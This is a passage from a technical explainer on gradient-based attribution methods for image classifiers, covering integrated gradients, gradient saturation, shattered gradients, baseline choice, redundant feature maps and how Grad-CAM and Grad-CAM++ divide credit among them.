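dy^c/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂y^c/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total rise, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, so

Σ_i IG_i = y^c(x) − y^c(x')

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

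IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂y^c/∂x_i (x(k/m)), for k = 1, …, m

For the two-input network min(1, i1 + i2), the output along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is min(1, 2α), so α* is 0.45. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each input receives 0.5, whereas the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both. With five steps, the sum gives each input only 0.4, for a total of 0.8. With 50 steps, the total is 0.96.

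*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the true difference in the network's output, and advises adding steps if it is further off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error of the integral. Errors at individual pixels can cancel in the total, however, so a small gap does not guarantee an accurate heatmap. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps tests this more directly. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reports that unevenly spaced steps reach a given tolerance with fewer gradient computations.

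Neither the plot nor integrated gradients detects every misleading zero gradient. For example, removing either input of min(i1, i2) at (1, 3) lowers the output to 0. On the path from (0, 0), the first input is always the smaller one, so the output rises linearly and α* is 0.9. The second input's gradient is zero along this path, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input. Adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders would attribute half to each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference for one attribution over the other "somewhat subjective".

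### The 2016 Inception study

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) introduced the scaling test, along with the first form of integrated gradients. The test used Inception, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier of the GoogLeNet design, and 30 randomly chosen photographs, each scaled up from black. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30 photographs, and for most by α = 0.2. It levelled off even for photographs whose final probability was well below 1.

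Softmax alone could flatten a probability, but the logits levelled off too as the scaling factor α rose. The distance between the inner-layer activations for the scaled image and those for the full image also stopped changing much, so the flattening began inside the network.

Inception recognised a reflex camera in one photograph with a probability of 0.9938. Sundararajan and colleagues added up the absolute gradients of each pixel's three colour channels and found that most of the pixels with high totals lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blackened those areas and ran the network again, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on those areas. The gradient of the altered image still fell mostly outside the camera.

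The rest of the path helps to explain this. At low α, where the gradient was largest, the brightest pixels were on the camera. The region above the camera gained importance only as α increased and the gradient shrank to almost nothing. Part of that shrinkage comes from the softmax factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.006 here, but this factor scales all pixels equally, so it cannot have moved the bright pixels off the camera.

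Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features saturate only later in training, once the network has learned those features well. If so, an accurate network can still have saturated gradients, and the local gradient may be least informative when a prediction is confident and correct.

### How much of the path is flat

Miglani and colleagues repeated the measurement on 2,500 ImageNet validation images and three networks, using the logit of the labelled class, a grey baseline and 200 steps. They then split integrated gradients at α* into two maps, one for the steep part of the path and one for the flat part, which add up to the ordinary map.

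| Average over 2,500 images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α* (90% of the rise) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Point at which 99% of the rise is complete | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Norm of the flat part's map divided by that of the steep part's map | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, steep and flat maps | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, steep and full maps | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
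| Cosine similarity, flat and full maps | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two unrelated ones. On Inception-v3, the steep and flat maps had little in common, and the full map looked much more like the flat one. Most of the full map came from the part of the path where the logit barely moved, although integrated gradients is supposed to capture the part where the network reaches its decision.

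Much of this is due to the length of the flat part, which on Inception-v3 covers 72% of the path, about 2.6 times as much as the steep part. The gradient spikes where the logit rises, but it stays well above zero in the flat part and accumulates over a longer distance there.

VGG-19's logit levelled off latest, although it is the only one of the three networks with hidden ReLU layers just before the logits. The final layers therefore do not determine how early the logit flattens along a path that starts from the pixels. ResNet-50's logit gradient cannot saturate at the last feature maps, but its average α* of 0.38 means that the gradient does saturate at the pixels.

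### Why a flat score can have a large gradient

The logit's gradient can be large even where the logit barely changes along the path. By the chain-rule formula above, the slope of the logit along the path is a sum over all pixels, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the path follows only one direction among them, so the logit can be steep in many other directions while staying flat along the path.

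Suppose two more inputs join the two-input network:

y = min(1, i1 + i2) + 2·i3 − 2·i4

On the path from zero to (1, 1, 1, 1), the last two terms always cancel, so the output levels off at α = 0.5 as before. The gradient is (1, 1, 2, −2) before that point and (0, 0, 2, −2) after it, so its norm falls only from 3.2 to 2.8. A heatmap made from the gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1) would show i3 and i4 but omit i1 and i2, which together account for the output's entire increase from the baseline.

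The cancelling gradients in this example are accurate, since removing i3 alone would lower the output by 2. In a real network, such gradients may instead be noise, and the gradient norm cannot distinguish the two cases. It also cannot rule out saturation, because the gradient may have vanished for only some of the inputs.

A test that takes less computation uses only the gradient at the photograph. It compares the dot product of that gradient and x − x' with the rise in the logit. For a linear network the two are equal. A dot product close to zero means the logit is flat at the end of the path, and gradient times input, measured from the baseline x', accounts for almost none of the rise.

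### Keeping only the steep part

Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which stops the integral at α*:

LeftIG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀^α* ∂y^c/∂x_i (x(α)) dα

Because the method drops the flat part, these attributions add up to 90% of the rise, not the 100% that completeness requires.

Faithfulness was measured by blanking pixels in steps of 10%, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, and computing the area between the two output curves. A larger area means that the ranking better matches the effect of removing pixels. Sensitivity was measured by randomly changing each normalised pixel value by up to 0.05, ten times per image, and recording the largest relative change in the map. Lower values mean a more stable map.

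| Network | Faithfulness: steep part | Full path | Flat part | Sensitivity: steep part | Full path | Flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

The steep part did best on both measures in all three networks, and the flat part did worst. Much of what accumulates on the flat part in these networks is therefore probably noise. The steep part's gain in faithfulness over ordinary integrated gradients is moderate, between 11% and 17%. The test also replaces removed pixels with the same grey used as the baseline, and removing pixels produces unnatural images, a general problem discussed in a later section.

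*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the flat part and shows an example in which the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives a convincing heatmap. Its remedy, like other later path methods, replaces the local gradient.

### Newer networks

Not all recent measurements agree with those from 2020. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) reports how much the attributions changed at each step of the path, averaged over 100 ImageNet images. For a ResNet-50 with newer weights, integrated gradients accumulated most of its attribution early, while the image was still far from the photograph. Miglani and colleagues had found the larger share on the flat part, which comes late. The baseline does not explain the difference, because both studies set it to zero after normalisation. The newer weights might, but Murphy and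 Shrestha did not test this, and "early" in their plot need not mean before α*.

The evidence for transformers, which are not convolutional networks, is indirect. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) kept or removed the pixels that an attribution ranked highest, retrained only the network's classification head, and measured the accuracy. On ResNet-50, methods with an explicit baseline generally did better than those without one, but on the transformer Swin-T, integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

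They suggest a long flat stretch as one cause, because integrated gradients scored about the same there as gradient times input, which uses only the end of the path, but they did not plot the score along the path to confirm this. They also suggest that interacting inputs cancel, as in (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1). Both gradients are zero everywhere on the path from (0, 0), so neither input gets any credit, yet removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding random noise to the images along the path restored the method's performance, which suggests that using a single straight path was at least part of the problem.

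These results do not provide a typical α* for current networks. Anyone who explains one has to make the plot.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient can also be misleading because it changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) named this fault in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They fed a grid of 256 closely spaced numbers into untrained ReLU networks and plotted the gradient at each. Neighbouring gradients were similar with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

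The gradient is the sum of contributions from every route through the network whose ReLUs are all on. Deeper networks have more routes, but two inputs share a smaller fraction of the active ones, so their gradients are less correlated. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that, for typical pairs of inputs, this correlation falls as 1/2^L with the number of layers L, to about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers unchanged, slow the decline. A 100-layer network with skip connections, batch normalisation and suitable scaling still has a correlation of about 0.7.

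These calculations apply to fully connected networks before training. Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed the same pattern at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, so the figures are not estimates for a trained classifier. But trained ReLU networks also have grainy gradient maps. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) links the grain to the sharp bend in the ReLU. Otherwise identical networks trained with a rounded ReLU had smoother maps. Smoothing the map of an existing network is riskier, because the result describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

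Saturation and shattering look different in a map of pixel gradients. Saturation leaves a gap where the evidence is, and rescaling the map for display then brightens the remaining gradient elsewhere. Shattering produces speckle, with isolated bright pixels and signs that flip between neighbours. Grad-CAM hides the speckle because it averages the gradient over each feature map, but shattering may still make the channel weights unstable.

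Recomputing the gradient several times, each time with added noise too weak to change the logit noticeably, helps distinguish saturation from a shattered gradient. If the maps differ widely, the gradient is shattered. If they agree but omit a region whose removal lowers the logit, saturation is the more likely cause. Both faults can occur together, as the noisy maps from the flat part of the path suggest.

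Some speckle has causes other than these two faults. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and the trained network was about as accurate as before, but the gradient maps were still nonzero in that corner. Kim and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and contribute to the gradient. The maps may also simply show that the score is sensitive to the patch.

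### How far the result depends on the baseline

Both α* and the integrated gradients depend on where the path begins. The factor x_i − x'_i is zero for a pixel that matches the baseline, so that pixel gets no credit. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that with a black baseline, black regions are missing from the map even when they contribute to the prediction. A grey baseline does the same to grey regions. The baseline can change from one to the other without the user noticing, because an array of zeros means black before the usual normalisation of the pixel values and grey after it.

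*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image or random noise. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration.

The images along the path also matter. Murphy and Shrestha showed this with a function of two inputs that has a single bump. They moved the bump around the baseline and measured the attribution at a fixed point some distance away. The attribution changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, although the function near the point stayed the same. Completeness held throughout, so checking the sum of the attributions does not detect this "shadow" of the bump.

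A darkened photograph still contains all of its evidence, so if a network recognises objects in dim light, its logit will level off early on a path from black. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it natural for Inception to tolerate changes in brightness. A low α* therefore shows that the logit is insensitive to brightness near the original photograph, but not which evidence the gradient understates. Finding that out requires covering regions, both singly and in groups, and comparing the drop in the logit with the heatmap.

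It is best to repeat the measurement from black, grey and noise baselines. If the logit levels off early from all three, the choice of baseline probably isn't the cause. If only the black baseline gives a low α*, tolerance to dim light could plausibly explain this, and the heatmap needs the covering test before anyone replaces its gradient.

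## Finding redundant feature maps and what they do to a heatmap

A heatmap can misplace credit even when the gradient is sound, because several feature maps in a layer often respond to the same thing. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, and many of them may respond to fur. A CAM method weights each map separately, so how bright the fur appears in the heatmap depends on how the method divides the credit among these maps.

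### Why trained layers contain overlapping features

Designers set the number of feature maps before training, often to more than the task requires, and ordinary training does not penalise two filters for learning the same pattern. In wide networks, the extra maps can become copies of others, as Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured the error without retraining. In their convolutional networks, each neuron in that layer holds the mean of one of the last feature maps.

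On CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify almost every training image correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from a group of this size, and the errors looked like unrelated noise. Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. The CIFAR-10 layer therefore held roughly five versions of the same information.

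The copies help the network. Once a layer has enough neurons to capture the features that matter, further neurons repeat those features with slightly different noise, and the final layer averages over them. The gap between the test error and its limit then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, just as the error of an average shrinks with repeated measurements.

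Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. They did not appear in the same CIFAR-10 network trained without weight decay, or in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even after Doimo and colleagues widened its last layer to 8,192 neurons. The widened ResNet-50 still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of the layer could not reconstruct the rest. Near-copies of the whole layer are therefore unlikely in a standard ImageNet classifier. They are more likely in a wide network trained to zero error on a handful of classes.

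### How much of a layer a task can do without

A layer can be partly redundant without containing duplicates. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked last-layer neurons at random from networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on them for a different task. With 20% of ResNet-50's last-layer neurons, the classifier came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random picks gave nearly the same result, so the useful information was spread throughout the layer.

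Their measure of this "diffused redundancy" is the share of neurons that a task can do without:

DR = 1 − (smallest number of random neurons that reaches the target accuracy) / (number of neurons in the layer)

The table gives the measure for a target of 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Flowers, with 102 classes, and Pets, with 37, are sets of photographs.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
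|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its neurons on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers. Redundancy depends on the task, so a layer may have many spare neurons for telling a cat from a truck but few for telling two kinds of flower apart. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to each other, so the CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates how many neurons ResNet-50 could lose on ImageNet, the task it learned. The VGG-16 row describes hidden units that come after the feature maps, just before the logits, so it does not directly measure overlap in the layer that Grad-CAM uses.

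Narrower layers had less redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in its last layer, it needed more than 90% of them to come close to full accuracy. They also tried two training methods that might be expected to change the redundancy: DeCov, which penalises correlation between neurons, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Neither made much difference, even when the dropout rate was varied from 0.1 to 0.8. A network may therefore still have redundant features even if its training discouraged correlated neurons.

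Discarding neurons hurt some classes much more than others. An average over all classes can therefore hide a class whose evidence depends on only a few feature maps. Anyone explaining one prediction should check redundancy for the predicted class and its closest rivals.

Counting active feature maps is a much weaker check for redundancy, because active maps may respond to different things. *CASE* (2025), a paper on class-specific heatmaps, reports that many channels are active for each class in VGG and ConvNeXt, and suggests that shared features dilute the class-specific signal. In a late convolutional layer of DenseNet, an average of fewer than 20 channels were active per class, but that layer adds only 32 channels, so the low count partly reflects the layer's size.

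### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measurement compares two feature maps directly. Flatten each map into a list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, average this similarity over the images that best represent each channel:

s_qp = ½ · (mean cosine on the images for channel q + mean cosine on the images for channel p)

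After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the cosine similarity of two feature maps lies between 0 and 1. It can be high merely because both maps are active everywhere. For example, the four-cell maps (10, 11, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although one rises wherever the other falls. Their correlation is −1, because correlation subtracts each map's mean first.

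Both measures need many images, because on a single photograph of a cat, maps for ears, fur and whiskers may all be active in the same few of ResNet-50's 49 cells. Across a varied set of images, their activation patterns will differ if they respond to different things.

To score a feature map against all the others in its layer, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, use the correlations ρ_ij between maps i and j:

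overlap of map i = average over all j ≠ i of −½ · ln(1 − ρ_ij²)

A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the sum behind this average, and a correlation of 0.99 adds 1.96. But a map with a near-duplicate can still have a low average, so each map's largest correlation is worth checking too. In a layer of 512 maps, a map that correlates at 0.99 with one other map and at 0 with the rest scores 0.004, while a map that correlates at 0.1 with every other map scores 0.005.

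Comparing pairs also misses overlap spread over a group. Suppose A^1 and A^2 are uncorrelated and vary equally, and A^3 is their sum. A^3 correlates at only 0.71 with each of them, yet together they determine it completely. Safaai and colleagues found that overlap shifts from single duplicates to such groups deeper in a network. CAM methods usually work on late layers, where pairwise comparison is least reliable.

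Linear regression detects group overlap by predicting each feature map's values from all the other maps. R², computed on images left out of the fit, is the share of the map's variation that the regression explains. In the example, R² for A^3 is 1. The fit needs many more data points than maps, so a layer with 2,048 maps requires thousands of images. Doimo and colleagues used the same idea to predict a whole layer from a random part of it.

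Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The number of directions needed to account for, say, 95% of the variance gives a single figure for the whole layer. The three maps in the example need only two. Nanda and colleagues found that a random group with more than about 20% of the neurons performed about as well as the same number of top principal components, which helps explain why so many different random groups work. However, a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on one class's logit, so a small number of components does not prove that the remaining directions are irrelevant.

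### Removing feature maps one at a time and together

None of these measures involves the class score. To include it, one can set each suspected feature map to zero on its own, then set them all to zero together, and record how far the class logit falls each time. If the joint drop is much larger than the sum of the single drops, the maps can substitute for one another.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) took small transformers trained to sort numbers and removed components whose importance the gradients had overestimated. Removing a single component lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points, though part of that difference comes from removing more components.

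The removal test cannot reveal substitutes among the last feature maps of a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, because each map contributes to the logit independently of the others. The drop from removing several maps together always equals the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. For example, removing one of ten identical maps with equal weights takes away a tenth of their combined contribution. Regression or correlation would show that these maps are copies. The removal test is more informative for VGG networks and for earlier layers, where later ReLUs allow one map to compensate for another.

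Measuring the drop in probability rather than in logits can suggest redundancy where there is none. Suppose a class leads its only rival by 10 logits, and two unrelated feature maps each account for 5 of them. Removing either map lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.993, a drop of less than 0.007. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. The joint drop is almost 38 times the sum of the single drops, but only because the softmax is nearly flat at a lead of 10 logits. In logits, the drops are 5 for each map alone and 10 for both, which correctly shows that neither map substitutes for the other.

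### Feature maps that look alike but do different work

Two feature maps with similar activations can still serve different purposes. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons and keys. They used concept relevance propagation to see how the network used these channels. This method passes a class score backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. Restricting the pass to selected channels shows what each contributed to the decision.

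On a photograph of a remote control, two of the channels, which respond mainly to round buttons, counted in favour of "remote control". A third, which responds to the layout of a computer keyboard, counted against it. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were reversed. A fourth channel had little effect on either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". Merging all four because they activate in the same places would erase distinctions the classification depends on.

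A little algebra shows why small differences can matter. Let A^2 = A^1 + D, where D is a small difference, and suppose the two maps have weights of 2 and −2 for a class. Their joint contribution to a CAM heatmap is

2·A^1 − 2·A^2 = −2·D

The shared part cancels, leaving only the difference, D. If D were exactly zero, merging the maps would be harmless whatever their weights, because the next layer would receive only their sum. High similarity between real feature maps doesn't guarantee that merging them is harmless, because with opposite weights the remaining difference can determine the result.

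The button channels are one example and do not show how common such groups are. Safaai and colleagues provide broader evidence from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, each trained five times on CIFAR-100. A feature map's overlap with other maps was almost uncorrelated (about 0.05) with a score that closely tracks its relevance to the class decision. They measured activations before normalisation and ReLU, so the correlation may differ for the maps that Grad-CAM uses.

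A replacement test addresses the objection. It predicts one feature map from the others with the regression described above, substitutes the prediction for that map, and runs the rest of the network. If the logits of the target class and its closest rivals barely change, the other maps can supply what the replaced map supplied. Safaai and colleagues ran replacement experiments of this kind and found that support from peer channels helped predict which channels a network could lose, beyond what task relevance alone predicted.

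### Splitting a feature map into copies

To see what redundancy alone does to a heatmap, suppose an engineer replaces a feature map A with m identical copies and divides every weight leading out of it by m. For each outgoing weight w, the next layer then receives

m · (w/m) · A = w · A

This is what it received before, so every class score stays the same for every image. A faithful heatmap should also stay the same.

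Grad-CAM passes this test. Each copy has only 1/m of the original influence on the next layer, so the gradient in each of its cells is 1/m of the original gradient. If the original channel weight was α, each copy gets α/m, and together the copies add

m · (α/m) · A = α · A

to the heatmap. This also holds in networks with hidden ReLU layers, because those layers receive the same inputs as before. A wide layer full of duplicates is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust a Grad-CAM heatmap.

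The engineer could also split the weight unevenly, giving the copies shares c_1 to c_m that add up to 1. Some shares may even be negative, such as 3 and −2. The network still computes the same function, and Grad-CAM's weights of 3α and −2α still add up to α. The general condition for any CAM method is that the weights of the copies must add up to the weight of the original:

Σ_l weight(copy l) = weight(original)

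If their total is larger, the heatmap counts the same evidence more than once, and if it is smaller, the heatmap leaves some of the evidence out. A later section applies this condition to Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which get their weights by running the network again.

Splitting a feature map can also cause problems after a method has computed its weights. Suppose the most important map in a layer has a weight of 1 and the next has a weight of 0.3. If the first map is split into ten equal copies, each copy has a weight of 0.1. Software that keeps only the maps with the largest weights may then discard all ten, although their weights still total 1. The full Grad-CAM sum is unaffected because it includes every map.

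### Why Grad-CAM++ changes the weights

Grad-CAM++, a widely used successor to Grad-CAM, does not meet the condition. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed it to solve a different problem, which *Grad-CAM++* illustrates with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Parts of an object activate 15 cells in one map, 4 in another and 2 in the third. The activation and the gradient are both 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere.

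Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 80 cells, which gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part of the object therefore appears only 13% as bright as the largest, although every active cell matters equally. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that this is why Grad-CAM can miss part of an object, or one of several objects of the same class.

The example works only if the gradient is zero in inactive cells. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit's gradient is the same in every cell of a given map in the last layer of feature maps, so a small active area does not reduce that map's weight. The fading can occur in VGG-16, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

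Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

weight_k = Σ_ij a^k_ij · ReLU(∂y^c/∂A^k_ij)

Published code usually computes the coefficients a from squares and cubes of the gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that wherever the gradient is not zero, this simplifies to

a^k_ij = 1 / (2 + S_k · ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij)

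where S_k is the sum of all activations in feature map k. Applying the formula to the three maps gives the last column of the table. The column before it gives the equal weights that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use to explain the idea.

| Active cells | Grad-CAM weight | Intended weight | Weight from the Grad-CAM++ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.19 | 1 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
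| 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The formula raises the smallest part's brightness from 13% to 57% of the largest part's. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, would give every active cell in this example a value of 1.

### What Grad-CAM++ does to copies

Splitting a feature map into m equal copies divides its gradient by m but leaves the sum of activations S in each copy unchanged. Write g for the original gradient in a cell. Where g is positive, the copies' combined weight from that cell is

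m · (g/m) / (2 + S·g/m) = g / (2 + S·g/m)

The original contributed g / (2 + S·g). The copies' total is therefore larger by a factor of

(2 + u) / (2 + u/m), with u = S·g

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, u is exactly what the feature map adds to the logit. As the number of copies increases, the factor approaches 1 + u/2.

| u | 2 copies | 4 copies | 10 copies | Limit |
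|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.075 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 6 |

Suppose a cat's head and body each add 2 to the logit, with equally strong activations over equally large areas. If one feature map responds to the head and four identical maps respond to the body, Grad-CAM++ shows the body 60% brighter than the head, while Grad-CAM shows them equally bright.

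In practice, equal copies probably cause only a small error. Lerma and Lucas measured S·g in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For one sample image, most values lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. The coefficients also clustered around one half across 10,000 images. When S·g is 0.15, adding any number of equal copies would raise the total weight by at most 7.5%. The effect becomes large only if a single feature map accounts for a large part of the score.

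Uneven copies are a bigger problem, because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. If two copies have shares of 3 and −2, Grad-CAM++ keeps the copy that raises the score and ignores the one that mostly cancels it. For small u, the total weight is then almost three times the original, or almost eleven times with shares of 11 and −10. Real feature maps are not exact copies, but the button channels show that similar maps can have opposite effects on a class. Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations of ordinary Grad-CAM also use only positive gradients, so they overcount in the same way.

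The positive gradients also account for most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM in tests. Lerma and Lucas multiplied 4,219 photographs by their heatmaps, which darkened the areas where the heatmap was dim, and fed the results back to VGG-16. When the heatmaps were computed from the logit, the probability of the correct class was on average 24% higher with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM, and 16% higher with a version of Grad-CAM that dropped negative gradients. When they were computed from the probability, the improvements were 27% and 25%. A heatmap that covers more of the object leaves more of the photograph visible, which may raise the probability without dividing the credit more accurately.

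The derivation does little to justify the coefficients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from one equation per class, which has infinitely many solutions because it contains many unknown coefficients. They treat these coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. They also apply an exponential function to the logit before differentiating. Lerma and Lucas note that exp(λy^c) would be equally legitimate for any positive λ, and would replace S_k with λ·S_k in the formula. How much weight equal copies gain therefore depends on an arbitrary constant.

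The formula can also produce very large coefficients when its denominator is close to zero, and Lerma and Lucas found some with magnitudes above a million. With feature maps taken after a ReLU, this can happen only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies those coefficients by zero, but with activations taken before the ReLU, the large coefficients could distort the heatmap.

### Explanation shift

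Feature maps that are exact copies are active in the same cells, so moving credit from one to another does not change the complete Grad-CAM heatmap. But interchangeable evidence can also lie in different parts of an image. For example, a network might recognise a cat from either its ears or its tail. A small change in the photograph could then cause an explanation shift, in which the bright spot moves from one to the other while the prediction stays the same.

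The function y = max(i1, i2) shows how abrupt the shift can be. The whole gradient goes to i1 at (1.00, 0.99) and to i2 at (0.99, 1.00), although the output is 1 at both points. Relative to a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.505 for the larger input and 0.495 for the smaller, so moving between the two points changes each input's Shapley value by only 0.01. The gradient is correct at both points, but it describes which input currently sets the output, and a viewer could easily conclude that the other is irrelevant.

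*On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about covering parts of an image. If the score does not fall when a region is covered, the region may be irrelevant, or the network may have switched to other evidence. The paper proposes Relative Attention Shift to measure how much the internal computation changes while the output stays stable, and Feature Dispersion to measure how widely that change spreads. It is a short, mostly conceptual workshop paper on ongoing work. It gives a good reason not to treat every shift in an explanation as an error, since the network may really have changed what it relied on.

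A measure for one form of explanation shift comes from Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. Their Explanation Reliability Index compares explanations before and after a small change and converts the average distance between them, the drift Δ, into a score:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A score of 1 means that the explanation did not change. The version for redundancy, ERI-R, makes one input feature an almost exact copy of another:

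x_j = α · x_i + √(1 − α²) · Z

Here Z is independent noise, and x_j approaches a copy of x_i as α approaches 1. The test then collapses the pair by deleting x_j and replacing x_i with x_i + α·x_i. It deletes feature j's attribution from the original explanation and measures the distance between the result and the explanation of the collapsed input. It averages this distance over several values of α.

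For integrated gradients on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ERI-R was 0.81 (a drift of about 0.23), compared with 0.99 for small random noise in the input (about 0.008) and 0.99 for changes between training checkpoints (about 0.013). Redundancy disturbed the explanations far more than the other changes did, although the changes were not matched in size. The test duplicates input features, so it does not directly measure what happens when credit moves between feature maps.

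The definition also penalises a harmless division of credit. Take y = x1 + x2, with both inputs equal to 1. Gradient times input gives each input an attribution of 1. After the collapse, x1 is 2 and receives an attribution of 2. ERI-R deletes the original attribution of x2, so it compares this 2 with only the 1 that x1 received before, which gives a drift of 1 and a score of 0.5. Adding the two original attributions before the comparison would give a drift of zero. Adding is the better choice for copies that activate in the same place, because a CAM heatmap adds them too.

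A high score does not make an explanation faithful. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method returning the same attribution for every input would get a perfect score and explain nothing. Their own method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect score is not evidence that it explains the network better. A large shift between two heatmaps is a reason to remove the two regions separately and together, to check whether the network can use either one. If it can, a heatmap that shows only one of them is incomplete, even if it is stable.

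## Replacing the local gradient

Plotting the same gradient better will not recover evidence that a heatmap has lost to saturation. Several methods keep the backward pass but use more than the slope at one point. Some average the gradient over many images, some divide a finite change in the output by a finite change in the input, and others correct the gradient with a second derivative. Most date from 2017 to 2024 and were tested on VGG and ResNet classifiers.

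These methods are worth the extra computation only where the gradient can saturate, for example in VGG-16 or at an early layer. At the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, the logit's gradient is already exact.

### Averaging the gradient at the feature maps

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, and its usual output is a grainy map of pixels. The same average at a late layer gives a coarse heatmap like Grad-CAM's. The most direct version draws a straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline, A(0), and those for the photograph, A(1). It then takes m steps along this line:

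L_ij = Σ_k (A^k_ij(1) − A^k_ij(0)) · (1/m) Σ_l ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij(α_l)

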